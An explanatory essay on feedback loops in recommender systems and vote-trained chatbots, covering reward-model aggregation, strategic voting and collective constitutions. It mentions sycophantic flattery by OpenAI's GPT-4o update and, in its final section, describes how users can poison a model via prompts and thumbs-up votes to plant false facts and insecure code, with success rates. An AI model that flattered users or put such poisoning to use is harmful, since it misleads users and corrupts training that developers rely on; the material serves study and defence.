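Recommender systems, the software that chooses which films, posts or products each person sees, had feedback loops long before chatbots did. A video site, for example, predicts how likely someone is to watch each video and puts the most likely ones at the top of the page. People can click only on what they see, and their clicks and votes help determine what the site shows next.

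A recommender system's records mix what people like with what the system showed them. Someone who has watched three crime dramas may love the genre, or may have watched them because they were at the top of her screen. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated what happens when a system keeps learning from such records.

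### Simulated audiences

Each simulated community had 100 users, and ten new items arrived every round. An item had a fixed value to each user, and users knew on average 98% of that value before choosing. They still favoured items near the top of the list, because each user multiplied an item's known value by n^(−0.8), where n is the item's position, and chose the item with the highest result. An item in second place therefore needed about 1.7 times the known value of the item in first place to be chosen over it, and an item in tenth place about 6.3 times.

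The researchers compared four common kinds of recommender with one that ordered items at random and an ideal one that knew everyone's true values. They measured how alike two users' choices were by dividing the number of items both had picked by the number at least one had picked. Because people with similar tastes should pick some of the same things, the researchers looked for overlap beyond what the ideal recommender produced.

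Recommenders trained only once made users' choices slightly too alike, but the choices then recovered. When retrained in each of 90 rounds, all four common kinds of recommender made users' choices too alike, and the excess kept growing without a matching gain in value. The users who got the least value were generally those whose choices had moved closest to someone else's. Listing the most popular items had the largest effect across the community, and matching items' attributes to users' interests had the smallest.

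*Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2020) simulated a feedback loop starting from about a million real ratings that 6,040 people had given to 3,706 films on the MovieLens website. The researchers ran three algorithms for 20 rounds, adding the simulated users' choices to the data each round. With all three, the average popularity of the recommended films rose. The share of the catalogue that was recommended to anyone shrank, most clearly with an algorithm that initially covered a fairly large part of it.

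They also derived how far each round tilts the data:

rise in average popularity = K × θ / (D + K)

D is the number of ratings already stored, K is the number the round adds, and θ is how much more popular the recommended films are than those in the data. Suppose there are a million stored ratings, a round adds 10,000, and the recommended films each have 300 more ratings than the average. The average then rises by about 3. Old ratings slow the loop much as reference data slow the collapse of an image generator, but their share of the total shrinks every round.

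Women made up 28% of the users and gave 25% of the ratings. Over the 20 rounds, the mix of genres changed more in women's profiles than in men's, and it moved toward the mix in the original dataset, where most ratings came from men. But the simulated users chose films only by their position in the list, so a woman who was recommended the majority's films couldn't turn them down. Mansoury and colleagues also point out that the experiment changed only the record of people's tastes.

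A recommender might change its users' tastes. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, modelled a single user whose interest in an item shifts by up to 0.01 each time the item appears, in a direction that depends on whether she clicks. She clicks 73% of the time when her interest is 1 and 95% of the time when it is 3. If clicking on an item increases her interest in it, each click makes the next one more likely.

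The system had 100 items and showed five at a time for 5,000 steps. With four of the five recommenders, all except the one that picked items at random, the items on display and the user's strongest interests quickly narrowed to the same five. Better predictions made the problem worse. Recommenders that knew the user's interests exactly pushed those interests to extremes faster than recommenders that had to learn them.

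The best remedies were to keep showing some items at random and to keep adding new ones. With five new items per step, the two recommenders that learned from clicks stopped pushing interests to extremes. These results assume that exposure can strengthen an interest without limit, which doesn't fit someone who tires of a song after hearing it fifty times.

Results from studies of real users are more mixed. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2014 analysis of MovieLens by Nguyen and colleagues, which found that both the recommended films and the films people engaged with became less diverse over time. They also cite a 2015 study of Facebook by Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, which found that people's own choices contributed more to echo chambers than the algorithm did.

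### Votes that everyone can see

Many platforms display the vote count beside each item. *Conformity bias* is the tendency to go along with the majority. The survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) describes how this bias can reinforce itself, because people who follow the majority make the data more lopsided, which increases the pull to conform.

A high vote count can't prove that earlier votes attracted later ones, because good items also attract votes. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) separated the effect of earlier votes from that of quality by changing counts at random. MIT News reports that they manipulated the ratings of 101,281 comments over five months on a news site that works much like Reddit.

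A false upvote made further upvotes 32% more likely, so if five readers in 100 would otherwise have upvoted a comment, six or seven would instead. The effect accumulated, raising final ratings by 25%. False downvotes didn't accumulate, because readers corrected them. The herding varied by topic and arose partly because people changed their opinions and partly because more of them voted. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, describes the result as path dependence, meaning that the final score depends on who happened to vote first.

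Early luck can also turn songs into hits. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts set up a music site where 14,341 people could download songs they had never heard before. Only some participants could see what earlier ones had chosen. Stronger social influence widened the gap between hits and flops and made it harder to predict which songs would succeed. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but any other result was possible. The pattern held in a later run with 2,930 participants who differed considerably from the first group.

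### Facebook's reaction weights

Facebook's software scores every post for each user, based on more than 10,000 signals, and sorts the feed by that score. In 2016 the company began letting users vote on posts with five emoji reactions, including love and angry, as well as likes. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post article based on internal documents, reports that from 2017 each reaction counted as much as five likes. Facebook reasoned that a reaction takes slightly more effort than a like and shows a stronger feeling.

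Nieman Lab (2021) describes a message in which an employee asked whether this would fill the feed with controversial posts and leave fewer agreeable ones.

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced a wider change meant to encourage interaction between friends and family. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article that also draws on internal documents, describes the point system Facebook used to measure the change. A like was worth one point, a reaction or a reshare without text five, and a significant comment 30, with multipliers that depended on how the people were connected. Zuckerberg said the aim was to improve users' well-being. The documents show that Facebook was also worried about a decline in comments and original posts.

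By the company's main measures, the change worked. People spent less time on Facebook, as he had predicted, but comments fell more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. In surveys that summer, though, many users felt that their feeds had got worse.

People who depended on the feed changed what they posted. One Polish political party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had led it to shift from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80% negative. Jonah Peretti, who ran the publisher BuzzFeed, complained that the ranking rewarded divisive material. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things white people are "guilty of saying", which drew 16,000 comments, many of them criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed was losing traffic at the time, so it had its own reasons to object. A Facebook spokesman said some partisan divisions had been growing for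 decades before the platform existed.

Merrill and Oremus trace how the value of two reactions changed, measured in likes:

| Date | Love | Angry |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, before September | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| From September 2020 | 2 | 0 |

In 2019, Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on posts containing misinformation, toxic material or low-quality news. Many of those reactions may have been objections. Zuckerberg had once encouraged people to use the angry emoji to show that they disliked something, but the software used angry reactions as a signal to show more posts of the same kind.

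After Facebook stopped counting angry reactions, users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and they were as active as before. Merrill and Oremus don't say how large the reductions were, and Facebook was adjusting other signals around the same time.

Reason (2021) objected that such coverage neglected the love reaction, which had the same weight as the angry reaction for most of this period. People clicked love 11 billion times a week and angry 429 million times, so at equal weights love added about 26 times as many points. This is a fair correction to the idea that Facebook's formula mainly rewarded anger. But angry reactions were concentrated on the worst posts, where they could matter a great deal. A quarrel in the comments could also add more points to a post than the emoji reactions did.

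Facebook tried to offset such boosts by halving the scores of posts it judged harmful. An average post scored a few hundred, but a few scored as much as a billion and stayed at the top of the feed even after halving. A fixed limit on scores would have prevented this.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

Clicks and reactions may differ from what people would choose on reflection. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested this on Twitter in February 2023. Twitter ranked tweets by predicting actions such as retweeting, replying or staying on a tweet for at least two minutes.

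The researchers recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each of them, along with the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. The participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from.

The table gives the difference between the two feeds in standard deviations. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

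| Measure | Ranked feed compared with most recent tweets |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

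Twitter's ranked feed gave people barely more of what they said they wanted, and with political tweets it gave them less. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site when they had it. A company that judged feeds by time spent would keep the ranked one.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the ranked feed, mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. It showed readers less hostility toward their own side, but about as much toward their opponents. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, they greatly reduced that hostility without showing people more from their own side. Asking people what they want can therefore remove one bias and leave another, although each person's third feed was drawn from only about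 20 tweets.

The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the study measured only their immediate reactions. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram by Guess and colleagues (2023), who found that ranking had no significant effect on hostility between political camps over up to three months. Those experiments couldn't detect a change like the Polish party's, where the ranking affects what people post.

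Pressing a thumbs-up button is more deliberate than lingering on a tweet, so votes on a chatbot's answers may be closer to what people would say they want. The two still differ, as the complaints about OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update showed.

### Where the two kinds of loop part ways

| | Recommender system | Model tuned on votes |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Selects items that already exist | Generates new ones |
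| Audience | Usually a separate feed for each person | Usually one model for everyone |
| Vote counts | Often visible to later voters | Usually hidden |
| Reach of a vote | Mainly the item, similar items and similar users | Potentially any topic |
| Undoing a mistake | Change the formula | Restore an older model or retrain |

When an unpopular post drops out of people's feeds, users can still find it by searching, and a change in the ranking can bring it back. A chatbot's unpopular answer exists only as a probability, which repeated tuning can shrink to almost nothing. Platforms also get a constant supply of new items from their users, which Jiang and colleagues recommend, whereas a chatbot's new answers come from the same model that the votes have already shaped. Botto partly avoids this by adding new image generators.

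People who supply content also learn what earns votes. The Polish party's staff had to notice the change in ranking and rewrite their posts. Preference tuning makes a similar adjustment inside the model, and can do so in one update without anyone intending it.

Separate feeds can protect unusual tastes that a single model would average away. The simulations suggest that they do so only partly, because many recommenders fill gaps in one person's record with other people's choices. A single model is less likely to sort people into filter bubbles, but this difference is shrinking as chatbots remember more about their users. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, one model learned to treat a vulnerable 2% of simulated users differently from everyone else.

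The herding experiments have little bearing on private chats, where nobody sees earlier votes. But because those votes are hidden, chatbot users can't correct a malicious vote on someone else's conversation the way readers of the news site could correct false downvotes.

The analogy with recommender systems is weakest in how far a vote's effects spread. Recommenders generalise to some extent, since a click on one thriller affects which other thrillers a person sees, but the click doesn't change the thrillers themselves. In contrast, hearts on farewells changed how Meta's chatbot answered greetings and gibberish. The simulations of recommenders couldn't have predicted this, because the items in them never change.

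The choice of weights is a closer parallel. Facebook decided how many likes an angry face should count as, and Meta's researchers later decided how much a predicted heart should count in training. Both weights were guesses about what the emoji meant, and side effects followed in both cases.

Facebook's formula was easy to change, but the company took more than three years to reduce the weight of angry reactions from five to zero. The delay came from deciding whether to act, and no technical design makes that decision easier. Employees had proposed earlier cuts, but managers turned them down. When a team proposed a related fix for reshared posts in 2020, Zuckerberg didn't want to pursue it if it reduced engagement. By contrast, OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update within days.

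A partial repair is harder with a model, however. Facebook could remove one emoji from its formula and keep everything else. A developer who wants to remove the effect of one kind of vote from a model's weights generally has to retrain the model without those votes, or go back to an older version and lose the improvements made since.

Sameness is also less clearly a problem in chatbots than in recommender systems. Recommending the same films to everyone gives some people films they like less, but giving everyone the same answer about whether antibiotics help against a cold is good if the answer is right. A chatbot developer can't tell from recommender research's measures of homogenisation whether the sameness is harmful or beneficial.

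Outsiders also have a harder time checking how votes influence a chatbot. Milli and colleagues could compare Twitter's ranked feed with the most recent tweets because Twitter let users see both. ChatGPT has no setting that removes the influence of past votes, so only OpenAI could make the equivalent comparison.

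## Whose preferences does a vote-trained model serve?

Even a company that can see every vote still has to combine the votes of people who disagree. Social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into one decision, offers many rules for this, and they can pick different winners from the same votes. Developers rarely choose a rule openly. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) points out that the mathematical objective used in training already acts as such a rule, often without anyone examining the values behind it.

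### The voting rule inside a reward model

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that developers who fit a Bradley-Terry reward model to votes from a mixed population are using the *Borda count*, which ranks options by how often, on average, people prefer them to the other options.

Suppose a chatbot can answer a question in three ways, A, B and C. Of every 100 voters, 60 like A best, then B, then C. The other 40 like B best, then C, then A. Voters see every pair equally often and always vote for the answer they like more.

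| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A beats each rival by 60 to 40, so it would win under majority rule. But B has the highest average rank, so it wins under the Borda count.

The reward model agrees with the Borda count because the best-fitting scores make each answer's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. A higher score means more predicted wins, so the answer with the most wins must get the highest score. In the example, the scores are about 0.30 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C. They imply that B beats A 58% of the time, although A won 60% of those votes. Collecting more votes wouldn't correct this, because no set of three scores can reproduce all three results. If the model initially gives the three answers equally often, preference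 tuning with β at 0.1 makes it give B about 95% of the time.

B could be the right choice, because no voter ranks it last, while 40 in 100 rank A last. But the model's developer probably never decided to prefer a compromise to the majority's favourite.

The result may not hold for all voting data. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Xiao and colleagues that preference tuning does respect pairwise majorities if a single person judges each comparison. Many chatbot votes meet this condition, since two users rarely see the same pair of answers. However, a reward model also learns from votes on similar answers, which probably brings back some of the averaging.

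Majority rule also has a problem, because voters as a group can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no ranking can agree with all three majorities. The same paper cites a result by Liu and colleagues that such cycles become almost certain as the number of voters grows, under general assumptions about voters' preferences.

### Which answers people compare

In the example, the presence of C decides the result, although C is nobody's first choice. Without C, A beats B by 60 to 40. If A and B appear equally often, B ranks ahead of A only when more than a third of B's contests are against C.

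Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, constructed an even more sensitive case with two equal groups of voters. The second answer comes top when a third answer makes up 2% of the answers in the data, but the first comes top when that share is 4%. They showed that direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains on pairs without a separate reward model, also follows the Borda count.

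In a feedback loop, an update can change the winner without any voter changing their mind. Suppose answers A, B and C start out equally common, users pick between two at a time, and each new version of the system gives answers in the proportions users picked them. B leads for the first three rounds, largely because it beats C so often. By the fourth round C has nearly disappeared and A overtakes B. A then keeps gaining, and the system ends up with A even though 40% of voters like it least.

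The Borda count can also favour an answer that few people value highly. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of users value long summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and short ones at 0. Another third value short summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and long ones at 0. The rest value medium summaries at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries are each worth 1.33 on average, and medium ones are worth 1. Yet if people vote according to the Bradley-Terry formula, medium summaries win 50.3% of their contests against each of the others and rank first.

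The researchers found a similar pattern in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric car. The option that ranked first under the Borda count was only the second or third choice of each political group. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers had to infer how strongly people felt from how many chose each option.

### Strength of feeling

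A vote doesn't record how much an answer matters to the voter. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Training on their votes therefore teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out.

Suppose 80% of students lose one point of value when the chatbot mentions the grant, and 20% gain ten points. Mentioning it is worth 1.2 points per student on average, but leaving it out wins 80% of the vote. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always find the option with the highest average value from such comparisons, even with unlimited votes. The Borda count does find it if voters differ only by the same kind of random noise on every answer, but here the differences depend on income and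 on what the answer says. The researchers also warn that giving strong feelings their full weight could lead a system to cater to people with extreme views.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much value training can lose in this way:

distortion = best possible average value / average value after training

A distortion of 1 means no loss, while a distortion of 4 means that users get a quarter of what they could have had. In the model, each user gives every answer a value between 0 and 1 and votes according to a Bradley-Terry formula based on those values. A number, here called c, determines how closely votes follow values. When c is 10, a user picks the answer they value more 73% of the time if the two values differ by 0.1, and 95% of the time if they differ by 0.3.

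Suppose c is 10, and 10% of users value answer X at 1 and answer Y at 0. The other 90% value X at 0 and Y at 0.03. On average, X is worth 0.1 and Y is worth 0.027. But the second group picks Y about 57% of the time, which gives Y nearly 52% of all votes. If the model gives Y, the distortion is about 3.7.

Randomness in the votes limits the distortion. People who barely care vote almost at random, so many of their votes cancel out. If they always voted for Y, which they slightly prefer, Y would win 90% of the vote however little they cared, and the distortion would have no limit.

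Gölz and colleagues compared standard preference tuning with *Nash learning*, which looks for an answer, or a random mix of answers, that no alternative would beat in a head-to-head vote. Nash learning doesn't give each answer a score. The table gives the worst possible distortion of each method when c is large and votes are plentiful.

| Method | No limit on how far the model moves | With a KL limit |
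|---|---|---|
| Standard preference tuning | At least about c, at most on the order of c² | Grows at least exponentially with c |
| Nash learning | About c/2 | About c/2 |

If each user votes only once, no method can guarantee a distortion below about c/2, so Nash learning does as well as possible by this standard. Under a KL limit, the sizes of the scores matter as well as their order, and a reward model fitted to a mixed population can get both wrong. Standard tuning can produce a distortion above any bound based on c if the two answers in each pair aren't drawn independently.

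These are worst cases, and typical losses could be much smaller. Estimating them requires knowing how much real users value different answers, which votes don't record. Nash learning also isn't always better. In the example with three answers, it would pick A, but B would be worth more on average if the majority liked B almost as much and the minority hated A. The average is also a debatable standard, because it lets a large gain for a few people outweigh small losses for many.

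A reward model fitted to everyone's votes represents the preferences of what Gölz and colleagues call a "mythical user", whose tastes best explain all the votes. This user may not resemble anyone who voted.

Developers can at least look for disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that estimate a range of scores for each answer, using a public Anthropic dataset in which half the judgements concerned helpfulness and half concerned harmlessness. They tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A standard reward model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one for 25.1% of the prompts. One of the new models preferred the harmful answer for 13.4% when it was set to mark down answers with a wide range of scores. It was two percentage points less accurate than the standard model at judging helpfulness.

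Marking down every divisive answer could make the Pell Grant problem worse, because information about the grant divides students too. A developer would still have to find out why people disagreed. Tracking which votes came from the same person helps, and Shirali and colleagues showed that linking even two votes per person allows a partial correction.

### When honest voting doesn't pay

Under the Borda count, people can sometimes get a better result by lying about their preferences. In the example, the majority wants A but gets B. If all 60 of its members claim to prefer C to B, B's average win rate drops to 40%, C's rises to 50%, and A wins with 60%. A would still win if only 21 of them did this.

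The minority can respond with the same lie. If its 40 members also claim to prefer C to B, C wins with an average of 70%. This helps them because they like C better than A, but all 100 voters would have preferred B to C.

A method is *strategyproof* if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that two recent methods for learning from diverse people are not strategyproof. With one of them, a single dishonest person can make the result almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. In the paper's example, that person disagrees with everyone else and exaggerates a preference about a feature of the answers that nobody cares about. Because the others have no preference about it, their votes don't offset the lie.

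The researchers also proved that, with k voters, any strategyproof method can do k times worse than the best possible result. With 100 voters, for example, it could deliver as little as 1% of the best average value. Their proof uses a theorem from the 1970s by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite, which implies that a strategyproof rule must either always follow the same voter or always choose between the same two options.

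A less arbitrary version picks the voter at random. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses this rule, called random dictatorship, as its main example of a strategyproof method. Voters can't gain by lying, because a voter's ranking matters only if that voter is picked, and then a truthful ranking gets them the answer they prefer. In the three-answer example, the chatbot would give A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. A minority would keep its share of the answers, but many users would get an answer that suits other users instead of them.

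Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise based on medians. Their method estimates each person's preferences separately and takes the median weight for each feature of an answer, making cautious assumptions where there is little data. If four people give a feature a weight of 1 and a fifth claims 100, the average is 20.8 but the median is 1. Under certain conditions, people gain very little by lying, and the result approaches the best possible one as the numbers of voters and votes grow.

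Those conditions are hard to meet with a thumbs-up button. The developer must know which features people care about and be able to adjust them independently. Each person must also judge enough varied answers to reveal their own preferences, and someone who votes once a month doesn't. The guarantee also covers only one person lying alone, so many people who lie together can still move a median.

An ordinary chatbot user has little reason to vote dishonestly, since one vote among millions changes almost nothing and the user doesn't know which other answers are competing.

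### When the measure takes over

Even if everyone votes honestly, a developer can lose sight of what the votes were meant to measure. Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, describes a couple on holiday in Europe who skipped the opera and cancelled dinners with a friend because they hadn't met their Fitbits' daily step goals. He doubts they ever decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

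As he defines it, value capture begins with a person or group whose values are rich, subtle or still developing. They then encounter a simpler version of those values, often a number, in their surroundings, and it comes to dominate their decisions without being adapted to their situation. In an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), he says that "the simplified version takes over".

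Nguyen's main example comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied American law schools. Before the magazine *US News & World Report* began ranking them, the schools pursued different missions, such as legal research or serving poor communities. Afterwards, most reorganised themselves around the ranking, because schools that fell in it lost donations and applicants. Nguyen notes that the schools may have only been responding to incentives, without changing their values. But he thinks many of the students were captured, since they came to want the "best" school as the ranking defined it.

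People can use a simple measure without being captured by it. Someone can count steps to get fitter, ask after a few months whether she feels better, and stop counting if she doesn't. What Nguyen calls *application capture* is harder to notice. People still describe their values in the same words, but they rely on the measure to decide whether they have lived up to them.

This fits OpenAI's release of the flattering GPT-4o update fairly well, since good A/B results outweighed the company's own rules against sycophancy. The quick withdrawal suggests that the measure never completely replaced the company's original aim. Commercial pressure could also explain the release, as it could explain the law schools' behaviour. An outsider can't easily tell whether a company has forgotten its original aim or still remembers it but needs the numbers to go up.

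Nguyen doesn't claim that value capture is always wrong. Ready-made values are efficient and easy to justify to others, but they fit particular people and places badly. The same is true of a pooled approval rate, which combines votes from someone enjoying a role-play with votes from someone asking about a tumour.

A small group can also take control of a system's aims when no one has mistaken a number for the value it is supposed to measure. This happens when Botto's largest token holders outvote everyone else. A richer measure of what people want wouldn't solve that problem, because the same people would still have the most votes.

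### Voters, the majority, an organised group or the operator

Voters have the most direct influence, but few people vote, as the rarity of hearts at Meta showed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that a model trained on the pooled judgements of an unrepresentative group doesn't optimise for society's preferences.

A vote-trained model may not even serve the voters well, because a judgement isn't always a considered preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often make up an opinion on the spot when asked for one. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from two datasets of judgements, the majority's verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings shifted by more than 13 points out of 100. A developer's choice of whose judgements to keep can therefore change the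 results substantially, though consistent annotators aren't necessarily right. Casual clicks may be even less reliable than annotators' judgements.

The majority's preference often wins, as in the Pell Grant example, and repeated training on a single score can eliminate a minority's favourite answer. But the Borda count can also pass over the majority's favourite, as it did with A in the first round.

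An organised group has an advantage over scattered voters because its members can agree to misreport their preferences in a way that would be pointless for one person acting alone. To plan this well, they would need to know which answers are competing and how the developer counts the votes, and companies seldom publish either.

The operator, meaning the company or person running the system, influences all of these. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) identifies three decisions that designers must make before any vote can count: whose values to include, how to measure them and how to combine them. Meta picked hearts partly for their link to retention, Facebook set how much an angry-face reaction counted, and Klingemann adjusts how Botto's votes count in training.

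On this evidence, a vote-trained model serves its operator first and its active voters second. Other users benefit to the extent that they want the same things. But operators don't fully control the result. The rewards OpenAI chose produced flattery, and the rewards Meta chose produced needless goodbyes, which neither company wanted. Users also have some power without voting, because they can complain or leave.

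### Voting on principles

Some researchers would rather have the public vote on how a chatbot should behave than on its individual answers. This avoids part of the problem of accuracy, because someone who can't tell whether an answer about medicines is correct can still say that a chatbot should admit when it is unsure. If people vote on principles before training begins, the model's own answers also have less influence on the options they see.

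*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes a project by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that works to give the public more say over AI. The project built on Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model to follow a written list of principles, called a constitution. The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region, but excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants voted to agree, disagree or pass on statements about how an AI should behave, and could add their own statements after 30 votes. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

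To choose among the statements, the researchers used software that sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted. They then multiplied the estimated shares of each group that agreed with a statement:

group-aware consensus = share agreeing in group 1 × share agreeing in group 2

Suppose 65% of people are in the first group and 35% are in the second. If 95% of the first group and 30% of the second agree with a statement, 72% of people overall agree with it, but it scores only 0.29. The statements in the constitution scored at least 0.723. This scoring method resembles bridging, since a statement needs support from both groups to score well.

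*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that a constitution is easier for the public to understand and debate than the choices of anonymous annotators, but it calls this collective version a kind of majority rule. That is only partly right, because the smaller group could block a statement that the larger one liked. But a minority too small for the software to treat as a separate group had no such protection.

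The researchers trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's own. The public's model showed less bias across nine social categories and did about as well on tests of language, maths, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the question positively where the other model refused to answer.

They had no direct measure of how closely the model followed its constitution, though. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows any particular principle. Principles can also conflict. The organisers' starting statements included one that the AI should protect free speech even when the content is offensive, and another that it should not say racist or sexist things. A person can agree with both, but their votes don't show which should take priority.

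The organisers made many other choices that affected the result. They wrote 21 opening statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's constitution. They removed or merged many contributions, leaving 275 statements, and afterwards combined similar ones by hand. They set the cut-off so that the public's constitution would contain 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. Huang and colleagues explain these choices and have published the anonymised data, so others can check how a different cut-off would have changed the result, which companies that train on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes rarely make possible.

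CIP later adapted the method for smaller groups. Its *Community Models* describes trials with partners including Sri Lankan journalists, Nigerian digital influencers and the Second Life Project, a community for people returning to society after long prison terms. Each community voted on its own constitution. For every question, the model drafted an answer, compared it with the constitution and revised it, with no retraining.

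The process brought out needs that outside experts might have missed. Members of the Second Life Project wanted the chatbot to send people to a lawyer before a parole officer. They also wanted somewhere to ask sensitive questions, because therapists employed by parole departments can pass on what they hear.

All three communities finished their constitutions, but members often didn't use the resulting chatbots much. CIP concluded that a shared constitution adds little to a personal chatbot, which people can instruct themselves. It expects collective rules to matter more where one system affects many people and none of them can change it alone, such as AI tutoring across a school district. The low usage doesn't show whether the constitutions improved the answers, and CIP hasn't reported testing this.

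CIP also found that people easily agree on abstract values such as fairness but struggle to define what these mean for a chatbot's behaviour. It suggests starting with specific questions that existing models get wrong. People would again judge individual answers, but their judgements would help in writing principles. They could then vote on the principles and mark answers that seem to break them, using each kind of judgement to correct the other.

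### Who sets the rules for the vote?

Baum argues that voting, whether on answers or on principles, can't settle who may vote or how to count the votes. Someone must decide these things first, and asking the voters to decide would be circular, because the result of that vote would depend on the same decisions.

The same problem arises with rules against manipulation, which Baum defines broadly as any action that changes the pooled result in the actor's favour. Teaching people ethics and spreading false information can both change how they vote. Most people would welcome the first and condemn the second, but a pooled vote records only the result. Baum concludes that the vote can't supply a standard for telling them apart, because that standard would itself affect whose values count and how. Botto faced this problem in practice in its vote on capping large holders' power.

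A community can improve its voting rules by voting, as democracies did when they extended the vote to women through decisions made under the old rules. But a community has to start with rules that no such vote has approved, and a group that already controls the vote can block reform. The operator doesn't have to decide on the rules alone, since laws can constrain the choice and outside experts or other affected groups can take part in it.

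Baum also warns that a company could use a biased vote to make its own preferences look legitimate, much as authoritarian governments use sham elections. A company that says its users chose a model's behaviour should therefore explain who voted, what they could choose between and how it counted the votes.

One of his suggestions is to limit what votes can decide. A separate ethical standard would rule out serious harm, and people's votes would guide the system within those limits. For a chatbot, users might vote on tone and length but not on whether a medicine is safe. Han and colleagues at Meta proposed a minimum level of helpfulness that works in a similar way. However, their helpfulness model also learned from people's choices, so it would still reflect whatever voting rule its training implied.

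## Can a few users steer a model through its feedback buttons?

Votes on ordinary replies can change what a model states as fact, so it is hard to keep questions of fact out of the vote. *Poisoning* means planting bad examples in a model's training data. The harm an attacker can do this way depends on which parts of an example they control.

| Attacker | Writes the question | Writes the answer | Gives the vote |
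|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Yes | No, the model does | Yes |
| Dishonest paid annotator | Usually not | Usually not | Yes |
| Someone with access to the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Most earlier research on poisoned preference data assumed that an attacker could write both the question and the answer. This makes the attack easier, but a feedback button doesn't let users do both.

### Planting false facts with votes

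*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), an MIT study since revised, tested whether prompts and votes are enough to steer a model. The attacker prompts the model so that it sometimes produces a false statement, and votes for that statement when it appears. The study simulated this on two open models with 7 billion parameters each, which is small by current standards. Each main experiment used 2,000 training examples, of which 200 (10%) were malicious and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary feedback. The study used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which trains a model directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, without a reward model.

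To find the upper limit on how much false knowledge preference tuning could plant, the researchers first gave the simulated attacker direct access to the training data. After tuning, the model chose the false claim in 97% of multiple-choice questions and repeated it in 93% of its answers to open questions. Its score on a short general-knowledge test fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%, so a developer who relied on such a test would not have noticed the problem.

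The results with votes alone were weaker and much less even:

| What the attacker promoted | False or insecure option chosen, multiple choice | Found in open answers |
|---|---|---|
| Invented animals | 51% or 65%, depending on the prompts | No lasting effect |
| False financial news | 80.7% | No lasting effect |
| Insecure program code | 53% | 60% |

Before the attack, the model chose the false claim about invented animals only 5% of the time. Each question had two options, so random guessing would select the false claim 50% of the time. The rise to 51% means the model went from nearly always rejecting the claim to choosing it about as often as chance, which is harmful but isn't the same as consistently accepting it. The 80.7% for financial news is clearly above chance, although the model had already picked the false headline 34% of the time before the attack.

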